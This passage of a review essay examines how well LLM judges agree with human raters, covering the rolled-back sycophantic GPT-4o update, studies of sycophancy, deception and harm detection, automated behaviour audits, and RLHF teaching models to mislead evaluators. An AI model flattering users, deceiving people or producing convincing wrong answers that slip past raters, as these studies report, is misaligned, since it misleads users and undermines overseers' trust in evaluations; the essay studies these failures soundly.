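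The Arena votes make the result more believable because they come from a very large number of people and also show small weights for headers, lists and bold text. Formatting seems to make people favor an answer slightly, but it raised the scores from several 2024 and 2025 LLM judges a great deal.

The judges' preference for markdown may be partly reasonable. In Soumik's larger set of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for maths and factual questions, where lists and headings can help, but had no overall preference in creative writing. Soumik suggests that the judges may prefer markdown on technical subjects because it really is easier to read. Testing this would require breaking down the two people's choices by subject too.

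Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference but didn't remove it. On the same scale as the length scores, Claude's preference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60.

### What developers want from code

Programmers have their own idea of good style, and it depends on what they are doing. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used real choices that developers had made between two pieces of AI output in three settings: autocompletion, editing existing code and chat. They then worked out which qualities had influenced the developers and which had influenced 13 judges:

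1. GPT-4o and three engineers described how the paired answers differed. Merging their descriptions gave ten qualities for each setting, such as clear code or good error handling.
2. GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair was better on each quality.
3. One regression predicted the developers' choices from these marks, and a separate regression did the same for each judge.

Comparing the weights in the regressions shows whether a judge cares more or less about a quality than developers do.

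In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanations of the code. GPT-5's weight was 0.36 higher than the developers', so the factor by which a better explanation multiplied an answer's odds of winning was about 1.4 times as large with GPT-5 as with developers. Mittal and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, but the judges still preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

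In autocompletion, by contrast, judges mostly gave clarity less weight than developers did. GPT-5's weight for clear, explicit code was 0.50 lower than the developers'. In one example, a developer chose a version that spelled out its starting case, while most of the judges preferred a more compact one. The developer, unlike the judges, would have to read and maintain that code later. Telling a judge to give style less weight might therefore bring its scores closer to people's in chat but move them further away in autocompletion.

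The results for individual judges are weak. Mittal and colleagues compared 13 judges on 30 qualities and found 35 significant gaps, but about 20 of the 390 comparisons would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Their test also treats the developers' weights as exact, although they are estimated from only about 500 choices in each setting. The broader patterns across judges are more convincing: eight of the 30 qualities showed a significant gap when the judges were pooled. But if the developers' weights are wrong, every judge will appear to be wrong in the same direction.

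### Human writing at the bottom of the table

Style may matter most when a judge compares AI writing with human writing. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 105 researchers compared anonymous drafts of literature reviews, which summarise the research on a subject. Each researcher judged topics in their own area, and people had written some of the drafts. An LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, then compared 500 of the same pairs.

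| Writer of the draft | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1449 | 2490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1286 | 2096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1136 | 1068 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117 | 1370 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874 | 761 |
| Qwen3 235B | 836 | 923 |
| Grok 4 | 799 | 521 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434 | 251 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

These are Elo ratings for overall usefulness. A human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time according to the experts' ratings, but almost never according to the judge's.

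The judge did poorly only on the human-written reviews, ranking human writers eighth out of ten. When the human drafts are left out, the correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the nine AI systems is 0.97.

Self-preference does not explain this result well. The judge ranked its own drafts fifth, while the experts ranked them seventh. One of those two places came from the judge ranking the human drafts lower than the experts did, so its own drafts passed only one other system. The judge also ranked GPT-5.2 and Sonar first and second, and neither is a Qwen model.

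A preference for AI writing in general fits better. Zhao and colleagues think the judge mistook the fluency typical of language models for quality. Qwen agreed with another judge, DeepSeek V3.2, about 75% of the time on overall usefulness, while its accuracy against the experts was only 61%. Two models that both favor AI prose would agree in this way even when both were wrong. The scoring lowers the accuracy figure somewhat, because the judge got half a point whenever the experts had no preference, whatever it chose.

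Still, the experiment doesn't isolate style. The human and AI drafts may have differed in length or formatting as well as fluency, and nobody rewrote a human draft in a model's style to see whether its score went up. Style could also have influenced the experts. They didn't know who had written each draft, but as AI researchers they may have recognised AI prose and marked it down. However, apart from overall usefulness, they preferred human drafts to GPT-5.2's most strongly on research suggestions and structure, which are mostly matters of substance.

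Other judges did better on the same task. The correlation with the experts' overall ranking was 0.47 for Qwen, 0.77 for GPT-5.4 and 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (The ratings in the table give 0.64 for Qwen, so Zhao and colleagues may have calculated the 0.47 from different data.) But a judge can have the same fault and still correlate well with the experts. If a judge ranked all nine AI systems in the same order as the experts but put human writers sixth, its correlation would still be 0.82.

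Testing properly for self-preference requires an independent measure of quality, such as the experts' ratings here. Without one, a judge that ranks its own answers first might be biased, or its answers might actually be better. Soumik raises this problem with comparing answers that different models wrote independently, and cites work by Yang and colleagues that found no strong link between self-preference and a judge's capability. Using a more capable judge may therefore not remove the bias.

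### Good prose and bad law

A Polish legal exam is a counterexample to the idea these cases could suggest, that LLM judges are sound on substance and unreliable on style. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates read the facts of a case and draft a judgment. The official examiners graded the models' drafts, with up to 90 points for substance and 10 for style and language. GPT-4o then graded the same drafts using the examiners' criteria and a correct legal analysis.

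| Model | Substance: examiners | Substance: GPT-4o | Style: examiners | Style: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

For GPT-4.1 and Claude, the judge's scores were within a point of the examiners' on style but at least 50 points too high on substance. The largest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points. The examiners found misapplied laws and some that didn't exist, and gave all three models zero. The judge, GPT-4o, gave each of them 28. The pass mark was 50, and every model failed with the examiners but passed easily with the judge.

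The agreement on style is less impressive given that GPT-4o gave all three drafts 8 out of 10, including the one by Bielik, a small Polish model, whose writing the examiners found too terse to understand. A judge that gives every draft the same mark will be close to the examiners whenever they give a similar one. The study used only three drafts and a judge from 2024, so it can't establish how well judges in general recognise legal style.

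It also can't show whether good prose raised the judge's marks for substance, because GPT-4o didn't distinguish between good and bad prose. The examiners' own experience suggests that polish can have this effect on people. GPT-4.1's draft in particular looked professionally written, and at first the judgments seemed legally sound even to the examiners. They changed their minds when they read the reasoning closely and checked the law.

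## Which alignment qualities do people catch that automatic scores miss?

The Polish examiners found the bad law because they read closely and knew what to check. OpenAI's release process for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o included no instruction to check for flattery. A few expert testers sensed that something was wrong, but the scores looked good. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days. This is a well-documented case of people noticing a problem that the scores did not capture, but it is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it first appears.

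### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models partly through reinforcement learning. A model answers a prompt, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this signal was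 easier to optimise than the others. This is an outsider's guess, but it would explain how one signal among many could have such a large effect.

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a release:

- Offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to test maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- Expert testers carried out their "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, mainly to track progress.
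- Ordinary users tried the model in A/B tests.

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No check in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

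OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

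The March version, which OpenAI had just restored, was also sycophantic, though less so. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The public outcry came only with the April version, so people may notice a sudden change in tone more readily than a gradual one.

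OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give expert testers' reports more weight, and let some volunteers try certain models before release.

### A warning, but perhaps not a diagnosis

OpenAI says its expert testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Their reports were a useful warning, but managers couldn't tell from them what the problem was or how serious it might become.

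Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a different account. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem informally but left it out of the official test results. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem, and OpenAI's decision was more at fault than its testing.

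Neither account shows that an LLM judge would have missed the sycophancy, because the release process didn't use one to test for it. OpenAI could have included such a test, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Some of the human results were misleading too, since ordinary users had preferred the new model in the A/B test.

The case does show that experienced people talking freely with a model can notice a problem before anyone has written a test for it. To find out whether LLM judges miss such problems even when asked to look for them, researchers need people and LLM judges to rate the same answers for the same quality.

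### Five traits in 25 models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made this comparison for five traits. The 25 models each answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the 2,500 answers, but no judge rated models from its own company. A group of 151 crowdworkers rated 300 of the same answers, with about three people per answer.

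Guardedness meant caution and refusals, and verbosity meant unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers. Responsive answers adapted to the user, and bold answers were original and opinionated. Deferential answers stayed within the request and withheld judgement. Deference overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same.

For single answers, the correlation between people's and LLM judges' ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When Contreras averaged the ratings for each model, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.78.

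| Trait | Reliability of people's average rating | Correlation between two judges | People and judges, single answers | People and judges, averaged by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

(The reliability and single-answer columns use the intraclass correlation, which also takes account of whether raters give the same scores and not just the same order. This is why the single-answer figures differ slightly from 0.14 and 0.60.)

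The correlations are low partly because the human ratings are noisy. This noise limits any judge's correlation with the average human rating to roughly the square root of that average's reliability. The limit is 0.66 for guardedness and 0.45 for deference. The judges came close to it for guardedness, with a correlation of 0.60, but fell well short of it for deference, with 0.14.

Neither the people nor the judges agreed much among themselves about deference, so the result doesn't mean that people recognised it and judges missed it. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferential depends on conversational norms, so the raters may have had different things in mind.

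The agreement figures are also somewhat inflated, because Contreras chose the 300 answers to include low, medium and high scores from the judges. When calculated from the judges' scores for all 2,500 answers, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 depending on the model.

Like the judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, these judges were better at comparing models than at rating single answers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when five models explained what teachers had meant in interviews. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the broad trend in trained raters' scores for the models, but its faithfulness and correctness scores for individual excerpts often differed from theirs, particularly when the speaker's meaning wasn't literal.

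Noise in human ratings can also make judges look more biased than they are. In Contreras's data, models' verbosity scores correlated with their word counts at 0.87 when judges gave the scores, but only 0.44 when people did. Most of this difference may be noise rather than a sign that people were paying attention to something subtler than length. The reliability of people's scores for each model was only 0.31, and correcting for this raises the correlation for people from 0.44 to about 0.79.

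One result for responsiveness is harder to explain this way. Contreras also had each model describe itself in a questionnaire. The models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, or 0.26 after correcting for noise. The judges' ratings and the models' self-descriptions may reflect the same idea of what a good assistant sounds like, one that people don't fully share. If so, adding more LLM judges wouldn't reveal the problem. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from 25 models and the difference would not remain significant after allowing for the other four traits.

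### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) provides the clearest examples of people catching sycophancy that LLM judges had missed. Two judges labelled replies from AI tutors, and the researchers reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed, labelling 520 of them sycophantic. They also reviewed 100 random replies on which the judges had agreed, and changed ten of the labels from pass to sycophantic.

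When the judges disagreed, one of them had presumably flagged the reply. Failing every reply that either judge flagged would therefore have caught the 520 without human help, but with ten false alarms. The ten overturned passes are more worrying, because both judges had missed the problem. The researchers found that the difficult cases often mixed reassurance, hedging, partial concession and correction. But they were reviewing their own study and settled the labels by discussion, so they may have been quicker to see sycophancy than an independent teacher would be.

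*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use long-term memories about their users, also found that its judge missed some sycophancy. On 50 answers, the judge gave the same score as people 54% of the time and came within one point 84% of the time. With scores reduced to pass or fail, kappa was 0.54, and the judge caught 81% of the answers that people failed. The researchers suggest that subtle differences in tone and validation can shift a score by several points.

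In other studies, LLM judges did about as well as people. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels for 300 replies with the majority vote of three human raters. GPT-4o matched the majority 81.5% of the time, while two people matched each other 75.2% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o did better than a person, because the majority vote combines three people's labels. If the labels were yes or no and everyone made independent mistakes at the same rate, a fourth person would also have matched the majority about 81% of the time.

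In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested judges on longer conversations, in which a simulated user keeps pushing for a certain answer over five messages. Their judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, scores each conversation from 1 (no sycophancy) to 4, based on the strongest sentence that unduly favours the user. The score is 2 if deleting that sentence would leave the recommendation the same, and 3 if deleting it would change the reader's conclusion. The score is 4 if the unwarranted claim is the whole point of the reply or keeps returning after the user pushes back.

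Under one of their rules, a reply fails if it opens with approval and buries a serious objection among minor edits. The gushing answer about the meal-box business would probably break this rule, even though it got full marks for correctness and completeness.

The judge's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.63 on a held-out set of conversations, down from 0.75 on an earlier set, where people's agreement with each other was 0.60. So this judge seems to recognise sycophancy about as consistently as people do, at least when it has detailed rules.

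Even an accurate sycophancy score doesn't measure how the sycophancy affects users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. LLM ratings of the conversations correlated strongly with research assistants' ratings. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user already wanted to do.

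Yet the conversations brought people who started with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Someone reading the transcripts would have correctly identified the sycophancy but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about its effect.

### Warmth

A model can stop flattering people and become cold instead. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore had their judge separately score how well a reply acknowledged what the user was going through. They told the judge to ignore the reply's warm words and check whether the rest still addressed that particular person. This distinguishes real attention to the user from a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry to hear that". On the held-out conversations, the judge's weighted kappa with human labels was 0.66, slightly higher than its kappa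 for sycophancy.

When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to prioritise accuracy, its sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7% of the relevant conversations, but its failures to respond properly to people's feelings rose from 5.5% to 42%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen a large improvement and might have released a model that users found dismissive. An LLM judge could detect the coldness, but only because someone had thought to ask it about that.

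Evidence from conversations between people also suggests that LLM judges can rate warmth well. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) used 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and several LLMs answered 21 questions about the support. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating.

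The judge's small lead means little, because the judge was again compared with a pooled rating. But its ratings tended to agree more with the experts' on questions where the experts agreed more with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two levels of agreement was 0.67 for the judge and only 0.17 for the crowdworkers. A developer who replaced this judge with crowdworkers would probably have got worse ratings of empathy.

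Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text. Their median agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a helper encouraged the other person to say more, 0.43 on whether the helper showed understanding by paraphrasing, and 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences.

People wrote all of the supportive messages in Kumar and colleagues' study, so its results don't show whether a judge would recognise the kinds of warmth that irritate people in chatbots, such as effusive praise or sympathy for a problem the user never mentioned. FIGS is more relevant because it tests AI replies and has a rule against inventing or exaggerating what the user feels.

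### Honesty

LLM judges often agree well with people about deception when the judges have the facts they need. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) includes cases where a programming assistant recognises that a task is impossible but gives a misleading final answer, and others where it helps a user deceive someone else. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) looks for lies by models that have a reason to mislead. Its human raters received the relevant policy facts with each dialogue.

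*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared an automatic deception monitor with the majority vote of human raters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared GPT-4o with one person on 50 answers.

| Study | Judge | Same label as people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | Not reported |
| *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* | GPT-5.1 | 93% | 0.82 |
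| *Confidently Deceptive* | Its own monitor | About 89% | About 0.75 |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight* | GPT-4o | 86% | 0.72 |

(The figures for *Confidently Deceptive* follow from its precision and recall.)

These are among the best results for any alignment quality, but the studies made the task easier in some ways. *Confidently Deceptive* left out the answers that people had labelled unclear. The judges in the top two rows were the best of several candidates. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, a judge had to reach a kappa of 0.70 and keep false alarms to 15% or less on two sets of 30 items. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met both requirements, so a developer who picked a judge without testing it could easily have chosen a worse one.

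Judges can also disagree considerably among themselves. On 600 answers, agreement between the monitor in *Confidently Deceptive* and three other models given the same instructions ranged from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63. The researchers point out that even high agreement would not show that the judges were accurate, because nobody knows for certain which answers were deceptive.

Agreement was much lower in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), where models bargained with each other and graders used a scale from 0 to 4. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations without seeing the LLM judges' scores. The researcher's scores exactly matched Claude Fable's 56% of the time, GLM's 44% and GPT-5.2's 27%. The researcher was also stricter, on average, than each of the three judges.

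The researcher may have noticed dishonesty that the judges excused, or may just have set a higher standard. The exact figures shouldn't count for much, because the 20 negotiations were deliberately chosen to be difficult, and the judges had disagreed with each other on 15 of them. But the researcher did help settle which judge to trust. On 12 negotiations where GPT-5.2's score was at least two points from both other judges' scores, the researcher gave the same score as Fable 75% of the time and the same score as GPT-5.2 17% of the time.

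There is little sign that people are especially good at recognising dishonesty in text. An ordinary user without the facts is less able to spot it than an LLM judge that has them. People are more useful for deciding what should count as deceptive in borderline cases, and for checking which judge applies that standard.

### Harmfulness

For harmfulness too, judges do best with questions that have a fairly clear answer. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) asked three judges whether models had complied with or refused requests for misinformation. In most languages, including English, Arabic, French and Turkish, the judges typically matched human labels more than 85% of the time. Agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. A developer with Igbo-speaking users would therefore need Igbo speakers to check the results, even if the judge did well in English.

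*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable dynamics in AI, asked six people and an LLM judge whether 90 replies broke a specific rule. The judge agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which was within 0.05 of the people's kappa with each other. The judge was compared with each person separately, not with a pooled label, which can raise a judge's measured agreement.

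Questions about values produce more disagreement, among people as well as LLM judges. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated how strongly 100 answers endorsed limiting people's rights, on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1's score exactly matched one student's on 80% of the answers and the other's on 62%, while the students matched each other on only 56%. Nearly all the scores were within a point of each other. The students gave the same score to 18% of the 11 answers written by GPT-4o.

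Bavaresco and colleagues got a much worse result for safety ratings of conversations, but it probably isn't typical of current judges asked about specific harms. Prompt wording can also change how many answers a judge labels harmful, so developers should measure the judge's agreement with human raters using the exact prompt they plan to use.

### Automated behaviour audits

AI companies now use LLM judges to look for several kinds of misbehaviour at once. Anthropic has used a tool called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model simulates situations that might lead the new model to deceive, flatter or help with something harmful, and a judge scores the transcripts. A blind spot in the judge could therefore affect a company's view of whether a model is ready for release.

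Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, checked a related tool against human labels. A researcher describes one behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions, and the tool writes scenarios and acts them out with the model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and had 11 models score them. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

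That is strong agreement, but with only 40 transcripts, the true figure for Opus could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, far too few to show whether the judge recognised sycophancy as well as sabotage. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of these two Claude models, which probably helped those models rank highest.

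Opus and the human labels agreed best when the behaviour was either very weak or very strong. Gupta and colleagues consider these extremes the most important part of the scale, because they usually report the share of conversations that score at least 7. But a conversation scored 7 instead of 6 counts as an extra failure, so mistakes in the middle of the scale can still change the result. The researchers looked at the few cases where one score was low and the other was high, and found no consistent pattern.

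Human readers can also confirm that a surprising score was right. Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed models to behave oddly in ten ways, and tested whether the tool could tell them apart from ordinary models. It succeeded for nine of the ten, but for self-promotion, both versions got similarly high scores. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the one with secret instructions.

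Some audits report only how well judges agree with each other. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), three open models scored transcripts from Petri. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75 for sycophancy, 0.69 for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and 0.63 for complying with harmful requests. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, but each agreed less with MiniMax M2.5. Without human labels, readers can't tell whether GLM and Kimi were both right or made the same mistake. The two judges of the AI tutors also agreed with each other when they passed ten replies that people later found sycophantic.

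## When are the human raters the ones who are misled?

Human labels can correct an LLM judge only when the raters are right. Ordinary users liked OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, and researchers have found several other ways human raters go wrong.

### Judging a model by its reputation

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) misled some people about which model they were using. Each of 162 crowdworkers worked with one of six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. They first saw a web page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of them, the page described the model they were about to use. Another third were "oversold" and read about a stronger model, so someone using GPT-3.5 might read about GPT-5. The rest were "undersold" and read about a weaker model than the one they got. Everyone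 then used the model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms.

Before typing anything, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations. For usefulness and ease of use, the gap was 0.43 standard deviations. Three tasks with the real model narrowed these gaps but didn't close them.

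The descriptions had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, as scored by GPT-5. Each step up to a better model improved the work by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step in the description, from undersold to matched to oversold, made a difference of 0.14, which could be due to chance. The quality of people's work also barely predicted how their opinion of the model changed, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor (0.47 and 0.50).

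Some of that contrast may come from the measurements. GPT-5's quality scores correlated at only about 0.30 with human raters' scores, about the same as the raters' correlation with each other. Noise like this would hide a link between quality and opinion. Asking people whether a model met their expectations is also close to asking their opinion of it. The effect of the description on first impressions is better supported, because people got their descriptions at random.

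Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, reflect users' expectations at least as much as they reflect the models. This warning is fair for satisfaction surveys, where people know the product's name, but too strong for Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until after the vote.

Hiding the models' names should help, but the experiment had no blind group, so it doesn't show by how much. In Surge AI's blind comparison, raters were almost evenly split between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while many Reddit users were complaining about GPT-5. This is consistent with names affecting people's judgments, though the two groups also differed in other ways. Blinding may also fail when raters recognise a model's style.

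### Convincing explanations

Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer can still accept a wrong one because it sounds right. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, can make this more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it increased the rate at which people approved wrong answers (the false positive rate) by 24.1% on a question-answering test and 18.3% on a programming test.

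Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help people check answers. Nineteen students judged answers to competition maths problems, half of them with the model's explanation and half without. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. This suggests that explanations were little help to students who could already do the maths, though the difference, about four judgments out of 152, is too small to show that they did harm.

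For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used LLM raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). They sorted answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a rater who saw no explanation had judged it correctly. The score for a model's explanations is the average accuracy across the four groups:

v = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

For example, v_FP is the share of wrong answers that raters reject after reading the explanation, counting only wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Because the groups have equal weight, a rater who approves everything scores 0.5, even if the model is nearly always right.

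Training one small open model on preferences lowered v_FP from 0.72 to 0.60 on grade-school maths. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers, and so removed clues that those answers were wrong.

New information helped raters catch errors. For maths, they saw how the answer compared with the model's other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they saw an outside fact-check. Rewriting the explanations in another style didn't help, nor did having the model state its confidence more carefully. The raters in this test were again LLMs, so the benefit of new information for people is likely but unproven.

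Extra time may also help raters who have some way to check an answer, as it helped the Polish examiners. But those examiners had legal training, and an ordinary user with an extra hour might still have admired GPT-4.1's draft.

### Answers that take the rater's side

Raters are especially easy to mislead about themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people read about a dispute in which other readers had blamed the narrator, then saw an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or didn't. In the other, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

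In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also felt more in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28% in the first and 10% in the second. In the version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, participants were again less willing to make amends.

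The second experiment doesn't prove that the chatbot damaged people's judgment, because nobody independently established who was at fault, and some of those who felt vindicated may have been right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using a puzzle with a known answer. Just over 500 people tried to work out the rule behind some numbers, which was "even numbers". Feedback that confirmed their guesses made them less likely to find the rule. Those who received this feedback and never found the rule still became 10.5 points more confident in their guess.

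A high rating from someone the answer flatters is therefore poor evidence that the answer was good. Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of reply, and comparing different kinds might have made some of them more wary. The researchers could also have had them rate replies about a stranger's dispute, where they would have had nothing to gain from a favourable verdict.

### Predicting preferences without reading the answers

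If people choose between answers on their merits, their choices should be hard to predict without reading the answers. Jiabing Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation*, found that such predictions were fairly easy to make in one dataset. People had watched a video and chosen the more accurate of two AI descriptions of the emotions in it. The researchers tried to predict 1,625 of these choices and measured their success with a score similar to accuracy.

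| What the predictor used | Score |
|---|---|
| Length of the descriptions | 56.1 |
| Which AI system wrote each one | 65.5 |
| Length and system | 65.8 |
| Trained judge reading the descriptions | 66.5 |
| Trained judge with text, video and sound | 66.8 |

The judges never saw the systems' names, but the writing was enough to identify them. A simple program that counted words picked the right system out of seven 99.5% of the time. When people chose a description from the system that usually lost, the trained judges still preferred the usual winner's in 63% to 80% of cases.

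This is damaging for the LLM judges, since they could get these scores without checking anything against the video. It is weaker evidence against the human raters. If one system's descriptions really are more accurate, people will choose them more often, and anyone who knows the system's name can predict this. Yang and colleagues say their results don't show that human preferences are a matter of style.

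Some preference for style is also harmless. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 43.9% of people preferred an AI's annotations and 23.4% preferred a human's, mainly for their style and structure. The two were about equally accurate, so it was reasonable to choose the one easier to read.

For future datasets, Yang and colleagues recommend matching the descriptions for length, giving each system in a pair an equal number of wins, and having several people rate each pair. They also suggest reporting separately how well judges do when people prefer the system that usually loses. They haven't yet shown that ratings collected this way would depend more on the videos.

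### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Companies can also exploit human ratings deliberately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the period before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

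A measured rating is partly luck, so picking the highest of several ratings favours lucky ones. If a company submits N identical copies with a true rating of β, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > β for N ≥ 2

where β̂₁ to β̂_N are the measured ratings and E means the average over many repetitions. Suppose each rating has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, which means a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would then come out about 20 points too high on average.

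Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where several of the researchers worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between.

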